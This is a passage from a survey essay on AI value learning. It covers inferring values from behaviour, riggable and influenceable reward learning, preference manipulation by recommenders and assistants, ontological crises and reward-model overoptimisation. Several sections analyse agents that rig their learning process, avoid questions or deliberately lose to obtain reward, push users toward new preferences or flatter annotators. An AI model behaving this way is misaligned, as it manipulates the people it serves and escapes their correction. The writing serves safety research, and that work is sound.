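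Suppose Viktor buys a packet of cigarettes every morning and tells anyone who asks that he wants to stop. The buying and the telling are both part of his policy, since talking is also behaviour. The table adds two more pairs that fit this policy, the one most people would give and its negative.

| Pair | What Viktor values | How he plans | What a machine serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
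| Indifferent | Nothing | He acts from habit, whatever he values | Anything |
| Greedy | Doing exactly what he does | Perfectly, one step at a time | Keep him buying cigarettes and saying he wants to stop |
| Anti-greedy | Doing anything else | He always picks the worst option | Prevent whatever he was about to do, including breakfast |
| Ordinary | His health, among other things | Well, except that he gives in to cravings | Help him stop |
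| Ordinary, negated | The reverse, including ill health | He works against his own values, with lapses | Make him ill |

The last pair fits because the two sign changes cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so $-p(-R) = p(R)$, the original policy.

One might hope that the machine could find a compromise that is tolerable whichever reward function is Viktor's. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, take any $R$ and its negative. The machine's regret under $R$ is the distance from the best achievable total down to its own total. Under $-R$ the worst policy becomes the best, so the regret is the distance from the machine's total down to the worst one. For any machine policy $m$, then,

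$$\text{Reg}(m, R) + \text{Reg}(m, -R) = \text{best total under } R - \text{worst total under } R.$$

One of the two regrets must be at least half of that range. Suppose the machine can either help Viktor stop smoking or hand him cigarettes, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The largest regret is then 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 under either reward function, and any other odds give a higher expected regret under one of them. This worst-case bound shows that observing Viktor cannot guarantee a good result, but it doesn't show that a bad result is likely.

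### Why preferring short descriptions doesn't help

Learners usually avoid results of this kind by favouring hypotheses with short descriptions, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring short descriptions does not rule out the indifferent planner, even though it looks contrived enough to be excluded.

Their argument compares description lengths, written $K$. Anyone who has a program for a pair $(p, R)$ can get a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. Anyone who has a program for the policy can get the indifferent pair by adding an instruction to return that policy regardless of the reward. If the added instructions take $c_1$ and $c_2$ bits, then for every pair that fits,

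$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_2 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

So no pair that fits Viktor's behaviour, including the ordinary one, can be much shorter than the indifferent pair. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. If the ordinary pair takes 100,000 more bits to describe than the indifferent pair, a learner that gives each $K$-bit description a prior probability of $2^{-K}$ will consider the indifferent pair $2^{100{,}000}$ times as probable. No observation will change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

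Part of this depends on the programming language used to measure description length. In some invented language, the single character 0 could stand for the ordinary account of Viktor. Description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if short programs in it can apply a planner, change a sign and wrap up a policy in the ways the argument needs. The inequality is a theorem for such languages. Armstrong and Mindermann believe ordinary languages qualify, since finding the highest-scoring action takes only a short loop, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

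They also conjecture that the ordinary account is much longer than the degenerate ones. Specifying Viktor's planner requires stating how strong each of his biases is in each situation. For example, the amount people are willing to pay for goods shifts after they see an irrelevant number, and it seems to shift more for chocolate than for wine. An account of his mistakes also requires decisions that his behaviour does not settle. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that the ordinary account contains a lot of extra information.

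The negated account doesn't depend on the conjecture. Changing two signs takes only a few bits, so Viktor's values and their reverse have descriptions of similar length. Small differences in length still matter under the $2^{-K}$ prior, where a description that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable. But which of the two is shorter could depend on how the language writes minus signs, which is a poor basis for a choice that affects Viktor's health.

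Other measures of simplicity work little better. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones seems to count against the greedy pair, which has to run Viktor's policy once for every action it considers. But the indifferent pair runs the policy only once, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to rewrite the other two so that they are nearly as fast. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, but a contrived account can meet that condition by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

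### Assuming a model of the person

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are premises about which parts of a person's behaviour reflect their values and which are mistakes. The behaviour itself cannot supply these premises. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) compare normative assumptions to the labels in a training set, because no amount of raw behaviour is enough without them.

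The most common assumption is that people are nearly rational, so what they usually do is usually what they want. If Viktor buys cigarettes on 29 mornings out of 30, a Boltzmann learner infers that buying them is worth ln 29, or about 3.4 units, more to him than walking past the kiosk. It treats the one morning he resisted as a mistake. The assumption is reasonable for drivers choosing routes, who get plenty of practice and have little reason to act against their own interests. It is least reasonable for addiction, where how often someone makes a choice is a poor guide to whether they endorse it.

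A learner can instead include a model of a particular bias. Suppose Viktor discounts hyperbolically, dividing each payoff by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and that smoking a packet gives him 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of harm a day later. At the kiosk, buying is worth $6 - 10/2 = 1$, so he buys. A day earlier, the same purchase is worth $6/2 - 10/3 \approx -0.3$, so he plans not to. This model explains both the purchase and the earlier plan, and if we treat the discounting as a mistake, each packet leaves him 4 units worse off overall. But we can't infer from the formula that the discounting is a mistake. Calling the craving a bias requires the normative assumption, which most of us would make, that Viktor's preference the day before should override his preference at the kiosk.

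Sometimes people's values are so obvious that researchers can fix them and infer the planner. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. With the reward fixed, they could estimate what the players believed about each direction of serve, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Few areas of life have such uncontroversial goals. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't optimise perfectly, or on distinguishing that inability from false beliefs.

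### When the model is wrong

Any model of a person will be wrong somewhere, and Steinhardt and Evans show how this can distort the inferred values. In their main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, and a learner has to infer how much she values having the task done. She puts it off until the last day. One learner assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After six days of procrastination, it assigned a very high probability to the finished task being worth less to her than the work. When she did the task on day nine, the learner treated the whole episode as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted hyperbolically, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

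A learner can also infer the wrong preferences if it misjudges what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. A learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password likes resetting it. Similarly, a learner that misjudges what a person is able to do may infer that they are avoiding an action they were never able to take.

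More data does not necessarily expose errors about what a person values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes their actual goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how they pursue it would push its accuracy below 99%. If we choose between the two models by accuracy, we may well pick the one that is completely wrong about the person's values.

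Values are hard to recover because nobody observes them directly. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains that if the true model is among those a learner considers, maximising predictive accuracy will also recover the hidden quantities, given enough data and some technical conditions. If it isn't, the number the program labels "utility" may just be whatever helps an incorrect model make good predictions. Steinhardt suggests testing models in many different situations, including ones unlike the training data, and expects that any feature of a utility function that could affect a choice somewhere would then have to be right. This would catch the mistake about boring tasks as soon as the goal disappeared. But it works only if the planner is held fixed, because Viktor's ordinary values and their negatives, each paired with its own planner, predict the same choices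 in every situation despite differing about nearly everything.

In an introduction to Steinhardt's essay, Shah suggests that a rough model of human biases would at least be better than assuming no biases, and that researchers could improve the model whenever they noticed it failing. This approach is sensible, but someone can notice that a model has misread Viktor's values only if they already have a view about what those values are.

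A commenter on the essay proposed a more ambitious solution, in which a sufficiently capable machine would treat value learning as a research project in anthropology. It would abandon a bad model of people, just as a scientist would stop fitting a straight line to data that clearly follow a curve. This deals well with models that predict badly, but it doesn't help choose between accounts that predict equally well, however capable the machine is. The machine could study what people mean when they talk about values, and reject the degenerate accounts because nobody would recognise them. That seems to me the most promising version of the proposal, but it assumes that people's own concept of values is the right one, and it relies on what they say and how they judge each other.

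### Evidence from what people say and judge

Viktor says that he wants to stop, and the simplest way to use his statement is to believe it. The normative assumption is that people's sincere statements about themselves track their values. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption, because the greedy account fits both his purchases and his words, which it explains by implying that he enjoys saying he wants to stop. Viktor may also contradict himself, telling his doctor that he wants to give up and his friends that smoking is the best part of his day, so the learner needs a rule for which statement to trust. Gorman and Armstrong add that people often don't state what they really want. For example, Netflix began with viewers' ratings of films but found that what people watched was more useful for its business. This shows only that viewing data served the company's purposes better, and those may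 differ from the viewers' purposes.

People's judgements about each other are another source of evidence. Most people who met Viktor would agree that he has a habit he would like to break. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about this must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Gorman and Armstrong's example is the assumption that someone red-faced and shouting insults is probably angry. Such assumptions seem too obvious to state, and programmers may build them in unknowingly when they label data or correct "obvious" errors.

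Using these judgements means assuming that people are broadly right about what counts as a mistake. People agree about Viktor, but not about every case. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Training a learner on such judgements requires choosing whose to use, and whether to collect them before or after people hear the argument.

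Looking inside a person's head might help to recover her values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two motives involve opposite rewards and lead to the same action, but the calculations behind them differ. An observer who could read those calculations and knew what each part stood for could tell the motives apart. For a human brain, working out what each part stands for requires further assumptions.

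A machine with a correct model of a person's mistakes can use it to exploit that person. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender whose goal was to get users to watch videos to the end. Some features of each video matched the user's preferences, while others, such as cliffhangers, worked on their irrationalities. A system that knew both the preferences and the irrationalities got users to finish about 77% of videos, compared with 46% for one that always picked the video they would like best. On a scale where zero is the value of doing something else, the first system left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. These figures depend on how the simulation defined its users, so they don't show how large the harm would be for real people. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly where possible, instead of learning biases and deducing values from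 behaviour.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Some mistakes happen because the person hasn't yet found out what they like, not because of bias or noise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider cases such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer learns how rewarding each choice was, while an observer sees only the choices. The true reward function stays fixed, so this models improving knowledge, not changing tastes.

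The first assumption is only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, which means the average reward lost by not always making the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which choice is best by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total lost by following these guesses is at most 1 more than the viewer's total loss. When the best choice depends on the state, the observer guesses whatever the viewer last chose in that state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

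In general, the observer can learn nothing else. Suppose there are three genres and the viewer picks thrillers every time. The rewards might be 1 for thrillers and 0 for the others, or they might be 1/3 for all three, and the viewer has no regret in either case. The distance between these two reward functions is about 0.82, so any estimate is at least 0.41 away from one of them, however long the observer watches. If the service loses its thrillers, the observer can't tell whether to recommend comedies or documentaries, or whether the choice matters. Some no-regret learners reveal more while they learn, but the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee it.

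The results are better if the viewer is Boltzmann-rational. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the viewer chooses according to a current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The observer records the proportion $p(a)$ of times that the viewer has chosen each option $a$, and estimates its reward as

$$\hat R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p(a) - \text{average of } \ln p \text{ over all options}\right),$$

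where β measures how reliably the viewer picks better options. (This version fixes the arbitrary zero point by making the rewards add up to zero.) If the viewer has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The observer now has a full ranking, and knows that documentaries are a much worse substitute for thrillers than comedies are.

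Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total error of these estimates over $T$ choices grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ if the viewer's own total error grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The average error therefore shrinks towards zero. The guarantee applies only after the viewer has tried every option, and it is weak when some options are very rare. The observer must also know β, because doubling it halves every estimate. Similar guarantees for the observer's predictions of the viewer's choice probabilities are still conjectures.

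This is possible because the viewer makes mistakes, and each one shows how much worse the second-best option is. But the observer can learn this only by knowing how the viewer makes mistakes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. Viktor has smoked a packet a day for twenty years, so he has had plenty of time to learn what smoking is like. The estimator would treat his choices as those of an experienced customer and estimate that he values cigarettes very highly.

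## Does the target stay fixed while it is being learned?

The learners in the last section could misread what Viktor values, but they couldn't change it. Function approximation normally assumes that learning a target doesn't change it. An agronomist's estimate of crop yields, for example, doesn't alter the soil even if it is wrong. But when a machine acts on values while still learning them, its actions can affect both the evidence it gets and the person it is learning about.

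### Can a machine learn a final goal?

*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) raises a puzzle about whether a machine can learn its deepest values at all. Machines easily learn instrumental values, which are means to something else. For example, the chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself to value its queen above its knights. But it will give up the queen whenever that wins the game, because winning is its final value, the end that its other values serve.

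Learning a final value is harder to make sense of. Learning means correcting errors, and an error is a departure from some standard, so a blow to the head that happened to improve someone's values wouldn't count as learning. But if a machine corrects its goal to fit a standard, meeting that standard is its real final goal, and the goal it corrected was only a means. Petersen traces arguments of this kind back to Aristotle and Hume.

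Dewey's value learner gets around the puzzle by never changing its final goal. It considers many candidate utility functions, gives each a probability of being the correct one, and maximises their weighted average. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, thinks Dewey's own formula blurs two ways of assigning these probabilities, and has the machine choose the action $a$ that maximises

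$$\sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u P(C(u) \mid w)\, u(w).$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far, $w$ is a way the world might turn out, and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the idea with a machine whose goal is to realise the values that someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. As the machine learns more about the writer, its guesses about the contents change, but its goal doesn't. Petersen quotes Bostrom's conclusion that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". On this reading, the target function stays fixed while the machine learns, as function approximation requires.

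The difficulty now lies in defining $C(u)$, since somebody has to decide what makes a utility function correct. Dewey claims that a value learner can learn any unknown utility function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. If they specify that habits reveal values, which would be wrong about Viktor, the learner can't correct the error through learning, because it evaluates all its evidence by that same rule.

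### A goal blended from simpler ones

Petersen proposes starting the machine with a vague final goal and letting it work out the details. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We could say that he swapped one final goal for another, or that he wanted happiness all along and found out what it consisted of. Petersen accepts either description as a case of learning a final value.

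To build such a goal, Petersen would give the machine many simple goals and rules for trading them off. The model is a decision that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa faced between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines that Raiffa and his wife scored the jobs on three objectives:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
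| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

The decision depends on the weights given to the simple values, and people worry about these weights as if some were better than others. Petersen takes this as a sign that the simple values combine into a further value, something like happiness, which the Raiffas were trying to identify. A machine would do the same by looking for the balance that best fits all its simple goals and beliefs. If it were partly rewarded for smiles, laughter, reports of happiness, ecstatic dancing and certain brain scans, it might infer that one thing underlies most of them.

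Using several signals improves on Hibbard's single one, because an animatronic figure that smiles would fail the brain scan. A powerful optimiser might still find something that satisfies every signal and isn't happiness. Petersen acknowledges a "recipe problem": nobody knows which simple goals, in what mixture, would produce the right blend, and with a superintelligent machine there may be only one attempt. The proposal also does not refute the original puzzle. Petersen says that the fit between goals and beliefs would be the machine's true final goal, which it could not learn.

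### Learners that influence the answer

A machine can influence what it learns even when the criterion of correctness is fixed. Armstrong shows this with an example borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch. A machine assigns equal probability to cakes being good and to deaths being good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask somebody which is good before it acts.

If the machine doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If it asks, it will do whichever it is told is right, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2, so it asks. It chooses to ask only because it evaluates each later act by the utility function it will have by then. If it used its present, evenly divided values instead, asking would be worth only 1, and it would choose not to ask. A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, makes the same point about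 a drone that has to deliver a sandwich.

Suppose the machine already knows the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5 because its values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead try very hard to get somebody to say "cake".

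Armstrong's remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the machine does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. A machine that is sure it will hear "cake" must therefore value cake already. The condition must also hold given any particular fact. Suppose the machine can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before acting. If somebody is about to tell it that the harder one is right, cake and death remain equally likely overall, but hearing this would cut its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. Without the stronger condition, the machine would avoid being told.

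*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops these ideas into two formal properties. It describes a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$, given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations.

- The process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment μ determines how probable each reward function is, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

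$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

- The process is **unriggable** if, at every stage, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent may end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 if the child's reward function turns out to be the banker's, $R_B$, while medicine gives a reward of only 1 if it turns out to be the doctor's, $R_D$. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what the child believes about the parents.

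| The child's prior belief | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Settles the answer | Riggable |

In the first case, a fact about the family determines the right career, and either parent can reveal it. In the last, the child isn't learning anything, and can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

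In the middle case, the average reward function is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. If it weren't, there would be one right career for families in which the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" is certain of $R_B$ but still thinks the family may well be of this kind, so the right career there must be banking. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" is certain of $R_D$, so the right career there must be medicine, which contradicts the first conclusion.

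A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that is worse according to every reward function it might have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, and the child knows that she will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child asks the mother, because the banker's reward function then gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor's reward function, which gives 1. But asking the father would have been better according to both the banker's reward function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, but that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces an agent that does.

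### When an unriggable process is not enough

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its colour, and it gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule, so that it gets the reward if its opponent's colour wins. The process is unriggable because each colour has a 50% chance of being the one whose victory is rewarded, whether or not the agent reverses the rule. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule and then deliberately loses.

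Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, usually over a larger set of possible environments, that gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour. For the child in the middle case, the matching process assigns reward functions to families as follows:

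| What the parents would say | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both banker | $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$ |
| Both doctor | $1.5R_D - 0.5R_B$ |
| One of each | $0.5R_B + 0.5R_D$ |

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to say banker or doctor, and the average of the first and last rows equals $R_B$. The child therefore behaves like someone discovering a fact about the family. The fact is strange, though, because when both parents favour banking, the reward function penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent suggested.

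The converse doesn't fix the chess player. An uninfluenceable process that leads to the same best behaviour would also have the player reverse the rule and lose, so making the target independent of the learner doesn't ensure that it is what anyone wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers pick a default policy, and the machine aims for the reward function that it would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with another envelope. A machine can't influence its goal if the goal is whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, but if the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write the message itself. If the goal is instead whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the machine on, writing its own message doesn't change the goal.

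This was tested in a small grid world based on the career example. The father stands one square away from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away in the opposite direction. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that has asked neither parent assigns each career a 50% probability of being right.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Reward with the remedy |
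|---|---|---|---|
| Both will say doctor | Takes the banker's money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first row repeats the cake problem. The standard agent estimates its reward as 4.9 because it still gives the banker's reward function a weight of one half.

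These scores depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the default policy had been to ask the father, his answers would have counted as correct, so the designers supply another criterion of correctness when they choose the default. The remedy also has a practical drawback, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must get a great deal right in advance. People who expect to make mistakes would probably want to be able to correct the machine later.

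### When people's preferences change

The parents in these examples have fixed opinions, but real people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. Correctly estimating what Alice wants at each moment doesn't determine which request the assistant should follow.

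One model uses a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The machine's actions can change θ. In one example, it can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores this at −100, but a Bob who already believes in conspiracies scores it at +100. Suppose the machine adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. If it shows him conspiracy theories three times, its total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting him therefore increases the total, and the increase is larger the longer the machine plans to continue.

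Adding memory solved the robot cook's problem with weekend menus, but it doesn't help here. A machine that keeps track of Bob's state of mind can predict each of his scores, and still has no way to tell which ones should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
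| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The machine may prevent people from changing their minds |
| The person's as it would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help people improve on that path |
| The person's at each moment, if the machine leaves its development unchanged | Often the machine can do nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
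| That of one version of the person, singled out as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every possible version, each of which must find the machine at least as good as no machine | Often the machine can do nothing |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come closest to the first answer. Standard chatbot training resembles the second, because annotators judge replies after reading them, which rewards replies that win them over by flattering them or hiding information.

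Satisfying a person's initial preferences may change them, even if the machine gains nothing from the change itself. Using those preferences as the target is therefore less safe than it looks. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though by then he scores every time step at −10.

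The fourth answer closely resembles the counterfactual envelope, because it relies on the preferences people would have had without the machine. It also fails Derek, who would keep dreaming of poetry even if nobody encouraged him, so the machine again pushes him into it.

Shortening the machine's planning horizon helps only sometimes. It rules out strategies that take many steps or bring rewards late, but it also leaves long-term harms out of the calculation, which is why a system optimized only for the next click tends to select clickbait. For long horizons, Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple class of cases in which outcomes are certain and the person can change once, irreversibly. They prove that if the person's highest possible average score per step is greater after the change than without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy brings the change about. A gain that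 recurs at every step eventually outweighs the loss from changing the person.

The mathematics doesn't show which changes are bad. Suppose the machine could introduce Bob to exercise, which he dreads now but would love once he was used to it. With the same scores, this is formally the same problem as the conspiracy theory example, though many people would want the machine to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that someone has to make a normative judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They add that people manage, without any theory, to help friends whose preferences are changing. This is encouraging, though a friend usually has less influence over someone than a system that talks to them all day and learns how to influence them.

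### When the world turns out to be different

A target can also lose its meaning when the machine's understanding of the world changes. Armstrong and colleagues mention in passing that a goal such as "do what the parent says" requires a definition of "parent". Any such definition depends on a model of the world, and a capable machine will replace its model with better ones.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a machine that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no such objects, and its utility function has nothing to apply to. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being a model of what the world contains. A machine could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sensory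 inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes. But its makers care about the room, and the machine might find it easier to tamper with the thermometer.

de Blanc's solution is to translate the old utility function into the new model. For each new state $s$, the machine estimates which old state $s'$ it corresponds to, and averages the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

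To find these probabilities, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's observations and movements as accurately as possible.

In the test case, a machine models its world as a corridor with four positions and assigns a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to the rest. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from the new corridor to the old one matches each end with the same end, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle position matches the old second and third about equally. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as one would hope.

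A different goal would have carried over less accurately. If the machine had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the fourth position would now be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, although nobody specified that the middle was half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

Value learning is hard partly because it has to translate values from a person's model of the world into a machine's. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values concern things in their own models of the world, most of which they infer and never observe directly. Someone may care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, not just whether the stranger looks happy. If people rank possible worlds from photographs, they will give lower rankings to worlds whose photographs show mass graves. A machine trained on those rankings may wrongly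 infer that people want mass killings hidden rather than prevented.

To do better, the machine has to find what people's concepts refer to. If it uses their model of the world, it repeats their mistakes and its plans may fail, but if it uses its own, the inputs to their utility function may not exist. Steinhardt warned about machines with a wrong model of the person, which designers can try to improve. Wentworth's problem remains even when the machine's model is perfect, because the person's model of the world is wrong and the designers can't choose it.

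Many concepts should translate well. Wentworth's example is "tree", which refers to a pattern that any observer could find useful, since examining one tree tells you something about others. Values that depend on something unreal are harder to translate. Suppose Marta puts flowers on her grandmother's grave every week because she wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy. A machine whose world model contains no ghosts could treat the flowers as worthless, or it could treat Marta as valuing the remembrance of her grandmother. Some people who stop believing in ghosts make the first change, and others make the second. Marta's utility function doesn't determine which she would make, so a machine that translates it has to make part of that decision itself.

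## How close must the approximation be?

No learner reproduces its target exactly. If a machine only predicts people's choices, a low error rate means a few wrong predictions. The same errors can matter far more if the machine searches for the outcome that scores highest on its learned proxy for people's preferences, because an outcome whose score is too high is more likely to be selected.

### Why a low average error is not enough

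Suppose a machine scores a million holidays for Marta on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores all of them correctly except a flooded campsite, which gets 1 instead of 0. No other holiday scores above 0.95. The average error is one millionth, and a test on a thousand random holidays would miss the mistake 99.9% of the time. The machine will almost certainly be right about a holiday picked at random, but if Marta asks for the best one, it will recommend the flooded campsite. PAC guarantees don't rule this out, because they only cover options drawn at random.

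A limit on the largest error would protect her. Let $f$ be the target and $g$ the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If $x^*$ is the best option according to $f$ and $\hat x$ is the best according to $g$, then

$$f(\hat x) \;\ge\; g(\hat x) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; g(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; f(x^*) - 2\varepsilon,$$

so choosing by the proxy costs at most 2ε. But a sample can't establish such a limit without further assumptions, because the proxy could be badly wrong about any option outside it.

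Errors spread evenly over all the options do less damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, an option that scores four points above average has an expected true value two points above average. Picking the option with the top score still brings a gain, but on average only half of what the score indicates. Searching harder makes the outcome worse only if the errors are larger among bad or mediocre options, or if extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve.

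### Catastrophic proxies that pass the test

Yudkowsky named the fragility of value in 2009 and supported the idea with examples of slightly altered values that lead to worthless worlds. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalise it as theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its value function $g$ is close enough to the human value function $f$, and then let it optimise the world.

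An optimiser takes $g$, a starting distribution $p$ over states of the world and a number $k$ for its optimising power, and returns a new distribution, $\Omega_k(g,p)$. When $k=0$, it returns $p$. As $k$ grows, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies on states where $g$ is close to its maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

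Let $V(k)$ be the average human value, as measured by $f$, of the states that an agent with power $k$ brings about. The proxy $g$ is η-catastrophic for $f$ if, whatever the optimiser and the starting distribution,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty} V(k) \le \eta.$$

Enough optimisation brings expected human value down to η or below, whatever method the agent uses. If η is the lowest value that $f$ takes, the proxy is catastrophic.

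The first theorem concerns a world with a finite set of states, $X$, which people rate from 0 to 1. The researchers accept any proxy that disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction β of the states. If people rate no state as perfect, and don't rate all states the same, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

Copying $f$ and changing the rating of the worst state to 1 produces one. If β is any smaller, the test allows no errors, so only $f$ itself passes.

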